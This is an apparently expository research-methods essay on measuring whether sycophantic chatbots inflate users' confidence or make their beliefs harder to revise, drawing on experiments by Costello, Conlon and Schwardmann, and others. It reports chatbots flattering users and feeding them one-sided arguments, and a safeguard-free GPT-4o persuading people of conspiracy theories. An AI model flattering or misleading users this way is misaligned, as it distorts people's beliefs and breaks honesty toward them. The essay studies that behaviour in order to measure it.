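A delayed test checks whether confidence outlasts the knowledge that justified it. Suppose a chat raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and confidence from 65% to 80%. Overconfidence is 5 points both times, which looks like sound learning. If accuracy has dropped to 64% a week later while confidence is still 78%, people are 14 points overconfident, because they have forgotten the facts but remember having understood them. The control group needs the same delay. It's best to assign each person at random to the immediate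 or the delayed test, because taking the first test is practice for the second.

Asking people to explain something can reveal a different kind of unearned confidence. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices exposed gaps that people had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

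A fluent chatbot reply could easily make people think they understand something better than they do. To test for this, researchers can ask participants to explain how it works, have a grader who doesn't know which group they were in score the steps, and then ask them to rate their confidence again. The explanation should come after the main posttest because writing it changes people's confidence. A question such as "What would happen if this part broke?" makes it harder to pass by repeating the chatbot's sentences.

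On debated topics, researchers can at least count the new arguments people report afterward. *Search or Chat?* (2026) did this for a chatbot and a search engine. Participants reported an average of 2.77 new arguments with the chatbot and 2.58 with the search engine, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 0.3. Their certainty was practically the same, at 4.37 and 4.36, but this comparison doesn't show whether either tool raised it. Researchers should also count arguments for and against the person's view separately, since a sycophantic chatbot could teach someone five new arguments that all support what she already thought.

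Asking people how much they learned cannot replace any of these tests. The students who used both chatbots rated their agreement with "I have learned skills necessary for solving this type of problem in the future", and the ratings did not differ significantly between the chatbots, despite the large gap in how well the programs worked. People can also become more certain while feeling they benefited less. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful than the ordinary one, although it left them surer of their choices on the tasks without a correct answer.

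### When nobody knows the answer

Nobody yet knows whether the council's weekend closures would reduce shop sales, so residents' confidence in that claim can't be scored. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) developed a test for such cases in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. The test checks whether changes in belief are predictable.

If a resident says 70% now but expects to say 80% after a chat, she should already be saying 80%. A person who weighs evidence correctly can expect to change her mind but can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Among many beliefs that start at 70%, some should rise and others fall, and the average should remain 70%. If beliefs that start at 70% average 80% after a chat, and those that start at 30% average 20%, people are predictably moving further towards the side they already favoured.

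The test can't show which of the two ratings was wrong. People who move outward may be too sure after the chat, or they may have been too cautious before it. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, conspiracy believers moved inward predictably, probably because they had been too confident at the start.

The beliefs also have to cover many unrelated claims. If every resident discusses the same closure and the chatbot tells them all about the same good study of shop sales, their beliefs may all justifiably shift in the same direction.

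Both ratings must be probabilities of the same claim. The confidence of the woman with 100 questions in her current answers rose from 60% to 70%, while the average probability of her *original* answers stayed at 60%. Real information should, on average, raise people's confidence in whatever they currently believe, so a predictable rise in that confidence is not evidence of bad reasoning.

Augenblick and Rabin's version of the test compares two quantities. *Movement* is the squared change in the probability, and *uncertainty* is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, which is highest at 50%. If *p* is the belief before the chat and *q* the belief after it, then

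movement − reduction in uncertainty = (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*)

Movement minus the fall in uncertainty should average zero when changes in belief are unpredictable. The average is negative when people move away from 50% and positive when they move toward it. For someone who goes from 70% to 80%, movement is 0.01 and uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.16, so the result is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

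Random error in the first rating can hide such a result, because regression toward the mean looks like predictable inward movement. If the errors are independent and average zero, they raise the score by twice the variance of the first rating's error. A standard deviation of 10 points in that error would add 0.02, changing the −0.04 to −0.02. A standard deviation of about 14 points would bring the score to roughly zero.

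Researchers can correct for this by asking for two separate ratings before the chat and using one for *p* in the first bracket and the other for *p* in the second. The error then cancels on average, provided that people don't remember and repeat their first number. A control conversation also helps, because its ratings should show the same false inward movement, which researchers can subtract.

Even with perfect ratings, a group can pass this test after talking to a thoroughly sycophantic chatbot. In the example with 100 users and two rules, the average belief in the narrow rule was 80% both before and after the chat, so the changes were unpredictable, even though 82 users had become nearly certain of something false. The test would detect the chatbot's influence if users always named their favourite rule, because their beliefs would then rise from 80% to 98%. Predictable drift is therefore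 good evidence that people misjudged the evidence at some point, but its absence doesn't show that they learned anything.

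## Testing whether a belief has become harder to revise

Suppose a resident leaves a chat 85% sure that shop sales would fall, and the next day a neighbour shows her the sales figures from a town that tried the same closures. She may drop the claim, or she may find fault with the figures and stay at 85%. Someone has to show her the figures to find out which she will do.

### High confidence without entrenchment

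People can be very confident and still ready to change their minds. In the two-rule version of Batista and Griffiths's model, an agreeable chatbot left 82 of 100 users 98% sure of the wrong rule. Their confidence was inflated but their belief wasn't entrenched, because any of them who then saw 14-2-8, which breaks that rule, would have abandoned the rule immediately.

Real people can behave similarly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief in conspiracy theories fell at every level of starting confidence, including among the most confident fifth of participants. Starting confidence did not significantly predict the size of the effect (p = 0.56). Confidence can even rise when people change their minds, as it did in Conlon and Schwardmann's economic tasks.

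Some AI researchers use "entrenchment" differently. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tested language models, not people, defines it as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leaning. Augenblick and Rabin's test is designed to detect this predictable drift. This definition describes how a belief changes during reasoning or a chat, whereas ours concerns how a belief responds to good contrary evidence. A person could drift further towards their existing view during a chat and still revise it normally the next day.

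### The contrary-evidence test

The direct test adds one step to an ordinary experiment.

1. Researchers randomly assign people to a sycophantic chat, an ordinary chat on the same topic, or a control conversation.
2. Everyone rates the probability of the same claim.
3. Everyone reads the same evidence against the claim, from a source other than the chatbot.
4. Everyone rates the claim again.

The result is the change between the two ratings. If people who had the sycophantic chat revise less than people who had the control conversation, the chat has made the belief harder to revise.

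Suppose the evidence is four times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, it should divide the odds of the claim by four. Someone who is 60% confident in the claim has odds of 1.5, which should fall to 0.375, or 27% confidence. Someone who is 85% confident has odds of about 5.7, which should fall to about 1.4, or 59%.

| Rating before the evidence | Expected rating after it | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
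|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 33 | 1.39 |
| 85% | 59% | 26 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 83% | 12 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 | 1.39 |

The person at 85% moves fewer percentage points than the person at 60%, but both move the same distance in log-odds, the scale on which equally strong evidence shifts every probability by the same amount. The person at 85% is therefore more confident, but her belief is not entrenched. A chat that raised people from 60% to 95% would cut their later revision from 33 points to 12 without making them less responsive to evidence. A researcher who compared only percentage points would wrongly report entrenchment.

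If the strength of the evidence is known, the researcher can also calculate how much of the expected revision took place:

share of expected revision = (log-odds before − log-odds after) / ln(4)

Someone whose confidence falls only from 85% to 80% has moved 0.35 in log-odds, about a quarter of the expected 1.39. A single result like this is weak evidence about one person, since a second rating of 75% instead of 80% would have raised the share to nearly half.

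Final ratings alone can mislead too, because the gap between 59% and 27% is left over from before the evidence.

### Choosing the evidence

The simplest evidence of known strength is a verdict from a source with a known record. For example, a panel might have judged many claims about town centres and been right about 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. A verdict of "false" from this panel is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (80% versus 20%). Participants need to see the panel's record before they see its verdict.

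Researchers can't say exactly how much a real study of shop sales should change someone's belief, but they can still use one by taking the control group as the benchmark. If the control group moves 1.0 in log-odds and the sycophantic group moves 0.6, the chat has reduced revision by 40%, however strong the study's evidence was.

Evidence can be accurate without being strong. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims in those experiments as true, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. That rules out persuasion by invented facts, but a selection of true facts can support a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine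 and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to argue *for* conspiracy theories using only accurate claims still raised belief by 4.6 points. Independent judges should therefore rate both whether the evidence is true and how strongly it supports or undermines the claim.

If the test uses weak evidence, everyone will look entrenched. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that argued against people's theories with facts and reasoning lowered belief by 10.9 points, while one that argued without them lowered it by only 3.8. But the evidence can be short. Conversations with about half as many words worked at least as well, and a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%).

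A written message also suits this test better than a dialogue. In a dialogue, a participant's objections affect what the AI says next, so stubborn and open-minded people read different evidence.

The evidence should come from a new source because the first chat can change how much people trust the chatbot. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after chats that promoted a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after chats that argued against one. If the same chatbot then supplied the contrary evidence, the groups could revise their beliefs by different amounts just because they trusted the chatbot to different degrees.

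After the final rating, researchers should ask participants what the evidence showed and whether it counts for or against the claim, because a person who misread the evidence hasn't resisted it. The main analysis should still include everyone, since the chat may have affected how carefully people read. It is enough to report how many people in each group understood the evidence.

Researchers should also search the transcripts for the evidence used in the test. If the chatbot has already discussed the same study, the resident may have taken it into account, in which case she shouldn't revise her belief again when she reads it.

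### Entrenched or unresponsive

Someone who barely changes her confidence after seeing contrary evidence may be tired, rushing, or repeating her last answer. Researchers can distinguish these causes from entrenchment by randomly giving half of each group supporting evidence of the same strength instead. The table shows what to expect from people who start at 85% confidence.

| | After contrary evidence | After supporting evidence |
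|---|---|---|
| Fully responsive | 59% | 96% |
| Entrenched | 80% | 96% |
| Generally unresponsive | 80% | 89% |

Without the right-hand column, entrenched people can't be distinguished from unresponsive people. Each person sees only one kind of evidence, so the comparison is between groups. With several unrelated claims, the same person could get contrary evidence on some and supporting evidence on others.

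Some people may also be slow to accept contrary evidence on any subject. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, gave people a simple visual task with no political content. Those with radical political views were worse at judging whether their answers were right, and their confidence shifted less when later evidence contradicted those answers. If people like this also use chatbots more, a study without random assignment could find that heavy users resist evidence even if chatbots had no effect on them.

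### The reversed-feedback task

Another way to test revision is to create a belief in the laboratory and then contradict it. *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs* (Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 99 young adults in Lübeck, Germany. Participants estimated quantities such as the heights of buildings and the weights of animals, and watched another person do the same. After each estimate they saw a made-up score, such as "better than 75% of the reference group". In one category, 70% of the scores were better than they expected, and in another, 70% were worse. Over 20 rounds in each category, participants came to think they were better at one than the other.

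In a second session, up to 24 hours later, the researchers secretly swapped the categories. Participants predicted their score before every round, so the researchers could estimate a *learning rate*, written α, from how far each score moved the next prediction:

next prediction = current prediction + α × (score − current prediction)

If someone expects to beat 60% of the group, learns that she beat 80%, and has a learning rate of 0.2, her next prediction will be 64%.

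Learning rates fell by about 0.16 from the first session to the second. People who were more confident in their beliefs before the second session had lower learning rates during it, though the relationship was modest (rank correlations of −0.27 for beliefs about themselves and −0.22 for beliefs about the other person). Confidence barely dropped even though the new scores kept contradicting the old ones. Schröder and colleagues concluded that new beliefs can quickly become entrenched.

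The evidence for entrenchment in particular is weaker than this suggests. Learning rates fell for both better-than-expected and worse-than-expected scores, so people also responded less to scores that fitted their existing belief, which looks more like general unresponsiveness. The study also had no group whose categories stayed the same, so we can't tell how much learning would have slowed in a second session anyway.

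Some slowing is also good reasoning. A person who thinks her ability is stable should average all her scores, so each new score should count for less than the one before. If she counts her first guess as one score, her average learning rate will be about 0.13 in the first 20 rounds and 0.03 in the next 20. That fall of 0.10 isn't a bias, though it is smaller than the fall the researchers found. They also note that changing a belief slowly can protect people from random noise.

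The task would adapt well to chatbots. Between the two sessions, half the participants could discuss their abilities with a sycophantic chatbot while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. If the first group then learned less than the control group from contradictory scores but just as much from supportive ones, that would be good evidence of entrenchment. Each person would also have many chances to revise, which would make the measure less noisy than a single pair of ratings.

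### Less direct signs

Researchers cannot calculate an expected revision for a matter of opinion, such as whether the closure is a good idea. They need to look for other signs of entrenchment, each of which could also have another cause.

Willingness to read opposing material is easy to observe. After the chat, the council could offer residents two articles, one of which opposes their view, and record which one they open. This would show whether residents will read contrary evidence, but not how they would respond to it. A resident may skip the opposing article because she has read it before, or open it to look for mistakes.

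Researchers can also ask what would change her mind. "Nothing" is a worrying answer, and so is a demand nobody could meet, such as sales figures from every town in the country. But many people have never thought about the question, and it's easy to give an answer that sounds reasonable. Researchers learn more by testing her answer. If she says that figures from one similar town would persuade her, they can show her some and see whether she changes her mind.

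Questionnaires about openness don't predict revision very well. In *Just the Facts*, people who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak revised by 3.5 points less for each standard deviation on that question, but a Bayesian analysis found no clear evidence either way. The number of friends and relatives who shared the theory didn't significantly predict revision. Costello and colleagues also reanalysed one of the 2024 experiments, in which participants had completed a scale of open-minded thinking. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation on the scale, but it was still 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below average. Participants had also filled in the scale about 12 days after the conversation, which may have influenced their answers.

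Psychologists who study attitude strength often measure resistance to a counterargument. The researcher gives everyone the same argument against their position and compares how much the chat and control groups change their views. This resembles the contrary-evidence test, but the strength of the evidence is unknown, so the results can show that one group resists more than the other but not that either resists too much.

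Resisting an argument can also strengthen the original attitude. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found that students who argued against a persuasive message without being swayed became more certain of their original attitude only if they believed the message was strong. Testing a belief with a contrary message can therefore change how firmly it is held, so researchers should judge the chat's effect only by the response to the first contrary message on each topic. The finding also suggests that a chatbot could entrench a view without hiding the other side. If it presents an objection as serious and then helps the user dismiss it, the user may end up harder to persuade than if it had never raised the objection.

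Finally, researchers can ask the same questions again after several weeks. If a resident is still at 85%, the chat's effect has lasted, but perhaps only because nobody has challenged her. If she is back at 60%, she may have forgotten what the chatbot told her. Persistence is therefore different from resistance to contrary evidence. Researchers can measure both in the delayed session by giving contrary evidence to a random half of the participants.

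### Conspiracy beliefs that moved

Psychologists long treated conspiracy theories as a standard example of entrenched belief. One common explanation was that the theories satisfy a need for control or certainty, so facts can't dislodge them. Results from earlier interventions seemed to support this. In the review *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, about half of the interventions aimed at reducing belief were priming tasks, such as prompts to think analytically, and most had small effects.

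Costello and colleagues suspected in their 2024 paper that earlier counterevidence had been too general. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each participant's theory and reasons for believing it, then had it argue against them in three rounds of conversation. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control conversation. Of the people who discussed their theory, 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

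The effect also lasted. When the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, average belief had changed by less than a point since the end of the chat. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

Later experiments replicated the fall, though not always at the same size.

| Experiment | Fall in belief relative to control, in points |
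|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024), first experiment | 16.8 |
| The same paper, second experiment | 12.3 |
| The same paper, sample of less attentive survey-takers | 11.0 |
| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* | 13.1 |
| Ballot and colleagues, COVID-19 theories, chatbot labelled as AI | 7.9 |
| The same paper, chatbot labelled as human | 13.8 |

People revised even the beliefs that seemed most entrenched, though by less than other beliefs. In the 2024 experiments, people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview still revised it by 5.8 points more than the control group did. *Just the Facts* also found a smaller effect for very important beliefs (9.8 points) than for others (14.7 points), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11).

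These results refute the idea that evidence can't change such beliefs, but they don't show that believers revised enough. In *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If one person's belief fell from 80.5% to 65.9%, that would be the right response to evidence about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. A good case against the claim that the moon landing was faked is surely much stronger than that, so someone who heard it and revised by only that much would have revised too little.

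### Contrary evidence after a chat

The conspiracy experiments tested beliefs that people already held, so they can't show whether a chatbot makes beliefs harder to revise. Testing that would require having some people talk to a sycophantic chatbot and others have a control conversation, then showing both groups the same contrary evidence. No experiment published by October 2026 seems to have done this. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chats made political views more extreme and more certain, but according to Hedrih, participants gave ratings only before and after the chat, so the results don't establish entrenchment.

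The study of students with faulty programs comes a little closer to testing whether beliefs became harder to revise. Bo and colleagues found that students changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones when they used the less sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.005, in a test that treated 576 answers from 24 students as independent). But the two chatbots supplied different evidence, so students who kept their wrong beliefs with the more sycophantic one may have been willing to revise them and had little reason to do so.

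The closest test comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, who asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, average belief started at about 55. When a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and another conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. A second experiment with the standard GPT-4o had a similar result, with belief ending 3.2 points below where it had started.

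Beliefs that a chatbot had just strengthened were easy to correct, which is encouraging. But this doesn't rule out entrenchment, because no group got the correction without first hearing the case for the theory. The nearest comparison is the group for whom the AI argued against the theory from the start, where belief fell by 12.1 points. Calculated roughly from the averages, the correction shifted belief by 0.81 in log-odds, compared with 0.49 in that group.

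The comparison can't settle whether the belief became entrenched, although the result looks like the opposite. The correction had the advantage of telling people to discard what they had just heard, and undoing the first conversation accounts for 0.58 of the 0.81. The remaining 0.23 is less than 0.49, but the correction was also narrower, since it rebutted particular claims and didn't have to argue against the whole theory.

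The experiment also differs from ordinary sycophancy. The AI was instructed to persuade participants who started out undecided, whereas a sycophantic chatbot usually supports what the user already believes. Participants were also told afterwards that the AI had misled them, which doesn't normally happen to chatbot users. The researchers list the entrenchment of existing believers as a subject for future work.

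### When resistance is reasonable

A person may have good grounds for revising less than expected, such as strong earlier evidence. Measuring revision in log-odds already allows for this in most cases, because strong earlier evidence raises her starting point without shrinking the step she should take. Someone who has read ten good studies and is 99% confident should fall only to 96% after the panel's verdict, and she will still score as fully responsive if she does.

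The exception is earlier evidence about the quality of the new evidence. If a resident knows that the comparison town shut its main car park in the same year, the town's sales figures are weaker evidence about weekend closures for her than for a neighbour who doesn't know this. She should revise her belief less than he does, even if she learned about the car park from a sycophantic chatbot.

Distrust of the source has a similar effect. Suppose she is 85% confident in the claim, and thinks the panel is equally likely to have its stated 80% record or to be guessing. She should then expect it to be right 65% of the time. For her, a verdict of "false" is only 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so her confidence should fall to 75% rather than 59%. In log-odds, she will revise a little under half as much as she should given the panel's real record,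 with no error in her reasoning.

She also has reason to trust the panel less afterwards. Chandra and colleagues modelled users who update their beliefs about a claim and about the chatbot's reliability together, and the same logic applies to any source. After the panel contradicts her, the probability she gives to its stated record being accurate should drop from 50% to 37%. For someone who was only 60% confident, it should drop to 47%. So if the same panel supplies evidence on several claims, people who began with more confidence can reasonably give its later verdicts less weight. Using a different source for each claim avoids this.

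Experiments confirm that the perceived source can matter a great deal. Ballot and colleagues gave the chatbot the same instructions for both treatment groups, but told one group that they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training. Those participants revised by 5.9 points more than people who knew they were talking to an AI, and saw their partner as more neutral. The people who knew it was an AI would have seemed much more entrenched if judged by revision alone. Perceived bias may have a similar effect, as indicated by the title of an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

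*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found similar effects whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. Across three of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more revised their beliefs modestly more. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of revision, but people with low trust still revised their beliefs by 10.7 points.

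Researchers can allow for distrust by asking participants, before they see the verdict, how often they think the panel is right. They can then compare each participant's revision with two benchmarks, one based on the panel's real record and the other on the record the participant believes it has. The resident whose confidence falls from 85% to 75% makes less than half the revision that the panel's real record calls for, but all of the revision that fits the record she believes it has. If the chatbot had told her that car-park owners were paying the panel, it would have made her harder to correct, even though she weighed the evidence properly given what she believed about its source.

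## Checks before accepting a difference or a null result

An experiment might find that residents who discussed the closure with a sycophantic chatbot became no surer of their views than those who discussed it with a neutral one. Sycophancy may have no effect on certainty, but there are other possible explanations. The two chatbots may have given nearly the same replies, the most annoyed residents may have quit, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Similar problems can produce a difference when there is no real effect. Researchers can check for most of these problems with data they already have.

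### Whether the chatbots behaved differently

A model may raise objections despite instructions to be sycophantic, or agree too much despite instructions to be neutral, so researchers have to measure how sycophantic the replies are.

The simplest method is to ask participants how their chatbot behaved. In the three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other. But people often don't notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic to them, so outsiders should rate the conversations too.

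*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for such readers, who rate eight statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. Three statements cover uncritical agreement, three cover obsequiousness (such as "Showed excessive flattery"), and two cover excitement. The researchers developed and tested the scale with 877 people. In one study, chatbots told to agree and flatter averaged 4.09 and those told to challenge the user averaged 2.70, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations. In the next study, the gap was 1.6 standard deviations.

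It's best to report the three parts separately, because two chatbots could get the same total while behaving quite differently. Excitement differed by only about 0.4 points between the two kinds of chatbot. Readers who saw more excitement trusted the chatbot more, while those who saw more obsequiousness trusted it less.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and the gap grew to between 4.5 and 5.1 standard deviations. This makes automated rating look practical, but each model rated each conversation only once, so we don't know how stable the ratings are. GPT-4 gave the sycophantic chatbots an average of 4.91 out of 5, so its ratings can barely distinguish very sycophantic chatbots from extremely sycophantic ones. The paper also names different model versions in its methods and discussion, so the ratings would be hard to reproduce exactly.

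None of the eight statements covers which facts the chatbot supplied, and one-sided facts seem to affect beliefs more than flattery does. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore listed 201 considerations for and against the choices and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. They compared the model's ratings with human ratings for a random subset of conversations. The 62% and 77% shares of supporting arguments for the ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots come from these counts.

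The percentage of arguments that are supporting doesn't show how many arguments a reply contains. A reply with only supporting arguments scores 100% whether it has one or ten, and a reply with no arguments on either side has no score. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with other models, they counted replies with no arguments as 50%, which applied to about a quarter of cases. Researchers should report the number of arguments on each side as well as the percentage.

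### What users contribute to a transcript

A chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user writes. A user who asks about the drawbacks of her plan will hear some, even from a sycophantic chatbot. If she then becomes more moderate, the arguments may have persuaded her, or she may have asked because she was already having doubts. A correlation between one-sided transcripts and stronger views can't separate these explanations.

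Researchers can compare the chatbots without this influence by sending each one the same messages. Conlon and Schwardmann rated each chatbot's first replies to 60 fixed opening messages, one for each of the two leanings in each of their 30 tasks. The table shows how much more likely a chatbot was to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Difference |
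|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 29 points | 59 points | 30 points |
| First replies to fixed messages | 23 points | 66 points | 43 points |

The chatbots differed more in their first replies than over whole conversations. Users may have prompted the sycophantic chatbot to raise objections, or it may have run out of supporting points. Both rows are useful because the fixed messages allow a fair comparison of the chatbots and the conversations show what participants read.

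Researchers should include every participant in the main analysis, even when the chatbot failed to follow its instructions, and report the number of failures. Users influence whether the chatbot follows its instructions, so discarding the failed conversations could remove argumentative people from the sycophantic group and agreeable people from the neutral one.

### People who leave before the final rating

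Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay that way if people drop out. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, 16.1% of final confidence ratings were missing among people who saw random examples, compared with 1.8% among people whose examples fitted their guess. Differences this large across the five conditions would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). People who had just seen their guess fail may have been more likely to give up.

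*Extreme bounds* show how much damage the missing ratings could do. The researcher gives every missing person the largest possible change, then the smallest, and recalculates the average each time. Confidence fell by 56.8 points among the 83.9% of the random-example group who gave a final rating. If every missing person had gained 100 points, the group's average change would be

0.839 × (−56.8) + 0.161 × 100 ≈ −32

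If all the dropouts had lost 100 points, the average change would be about −64 points. The same calculation for people whose examples fitted their guess gives a rise of between 7.5 and 11.1 points. The two groups would still be at least 39 points apart, so dropout can't explain the difference. The bounds also assume extreme changes, since someone can gain 100 points only by starting at zero.

Smaller effects rarely pass this test. If confidence rises by 8 points after a chat and by 3 in the control group, and 5% of people are missing from each group, the 5-point effect could be anywhere from about −5 to 15 points. Each 1% of missing people widens a group's bounds by 2 points, so a few dropouts are enough to put most chatbot results in doubt.

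When extreme bounds include zero, researchers can calculate how much the missing people in the two groups would have to differ to erase the effect. In this example, those missing from the control group would have to have gained 95 points more than those missing from the chat group. That isn't credible, so we would accept the result. If 30% were missing from each group, a difference of about 12 points would be enough. That could easily happen, so we would distrust the result.

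Equal dropout rates don't guarantee comparable groups, because different kinds of people may leave each one. People with strong opinions may quit a disagreeable chatbot, while sceptics may get bored and quit a flattering one. Comparing the pretest ratings of the people who left each group can reveal such a difference.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

An effect is not significant at the 5% level when its 95% confidence interval includes zero, but the interval may also include large effects. If certainty rises by 4 points with an interval from −6 to 14, the data are compatible with no effect and with a rise of 14 points.

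An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would be important, such as 5 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true difference of −5 or lower and one of +5 or higher. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. A small experiment will often find neither a significant difference nor equivalence, in which case the result is inconclusive.

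Batista and Griffiths used a margin of 11.3 points to call their unmodified chatbot equivalent to the one with fitted examples. The 90% interval for the difference in confidence, calculated from their published test, runs from about −0.7 to 8.9. That is within their margin but would not be within a margin of 5 points.

The wider margin is hard to defend. It is half the standard deviation of the changes in the unmodified group, a statistical convention that doesn't depend on how large a rise in confidence would matter. By this standard, the 5.4-point rise in the unmodified group would count as equivalent to no change, because its 90% interval, about 1.7 to 9.1, falls within the margin. Yet the paper presents that rise as evidence that ordinary chatbots inflate confidence.

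The same rule gave a margin of 11.9 percentage points for finding the correct answer, although only 5.9% of people with the unmodified chatbot found it. Elsewhere the paper treats a smaller gap in discovery, 8.2 points, as a real finding. Testing confidence with a 5-point margin would have required about 320 people per group, roughly three times as many as the study had.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, set a better standard by choosing their margin in advance. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot and showed each person one of three labels or none. They would conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit if the 95% interval ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The table shows the largest benefit each interval allowed.

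| Label on the chatbot | Feeling less "in the right" | More willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| It may agree when you are wrong | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus a warning about harms | 0.20 | 0.09 |

None of the six effects was significant, but only two clearly meet the researchers' rule for accepting a null result. A third falls on the limit after rounding, and the other three are inconclusive. The paper's claim that labels "do not reduce users' susceptibility" is therefore too strong, especially for the feeling of being in the right, where all three estimates lean towards a small benefit.

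Large samples make null results more informative. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot had a near-zero effect on the gap between choices, with a 90% interval from about −0.09 to 0.03, so the result would pass an equivalence test even with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations.

Costello and colleagues reported Bayes factors as another way to assess null results. A Bayes factor of 5 against a difference means that the data are five times as likely if there is no difference as under a stated range of possible differences. The result depends on the range chosen, just as the result of an equivalence test depends on the margin chosen.

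### An average that hardly moved

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either adapted its arguments to the user's view or gave both sides throughout, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Participants rated self-driving cars on four seven-point scales before and after, and average attitudes did not change significantly (p = 0.397).

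This average would barely change even if the chatbots had made people on both sides more extreme. In a trial survey for choosing the topic, 45% of people were positive about self-driving cars and 40% negative. If everyone on both sides had moved half a point further toward their end of the scale, the overall average would have risen by 0.025 points. The test can detect a general shift for or against self-driving cars, but not whether views became more extreme.

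Among people who started on one side, Sun and Wang also counted how many kept their position or became more extreme. About 70% did so with the adaptive chatbot and 59% with the balanced one. These rates include people who didn't move at all, so they don't by themselves show reinforcement. The average changes listed beside them are instead higher for the two balanced versions (0.45 each) than for the two adaptive ones (0.34 and 0.40). If each rate is based on about 100 people, the gap of about 11 percentage points also has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance.

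The chatbots may not have seemed very different to users. On seven-point scales, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 4.58 for adapting to their views and the balanced one 4.01. The complimentary and neutral versions scored 4.97 and 4.81 for warmth and praise, much closer than the 5.22 and 4.52 in an earlier trial. Given the standard errors in the paper, the gap between 4.97 and 4.81 should have a p-value of about 0.3, not the published 0.012, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. The neutral version was also more formal, so a difference in effect between it and the complimentary version might not be due to compliments.

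The study is therefore weak evidence that agreement leaves attitudes unchanged. A better test would use the existing ratings to compare average outward movement between the adaptive and balanced chatbots, with a confidence interval for the difference.

### Choosing one main outcome

A chatbot experiment can measure attitude, extremity, two kinds of certainty, confidence, accuracy and revision, and score several of them in more than one way. If the chatbot has no real effect on any of the outcomes and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 40% with ten independent outcomes and 64% with twenty.

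The researcher should name one primary outcome before collecting data. For confidence inflation, a good choice is the change in overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) on questions with known answers, compared between the chat and control groups. Other outcomes can support or complicate the main result, but the researcher should correct them for the number of tests. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. False discovery rate methods instead limit the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant.

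Naveed and Fain used both corrections. They found no significant difference between their four chatbots in the average change in certainty, then examined how often certainty fell. It fell in 13.9% of discussions with an "objective" chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. That difference was significant after the Holm correction (p = 0.0065), but the overall test of whether the four chatbots differed on this outcome was not significant after correcting for the other outcomes (p = 0.056). The result is promising, and the next experiment could make falls in certainty its primary outcome.

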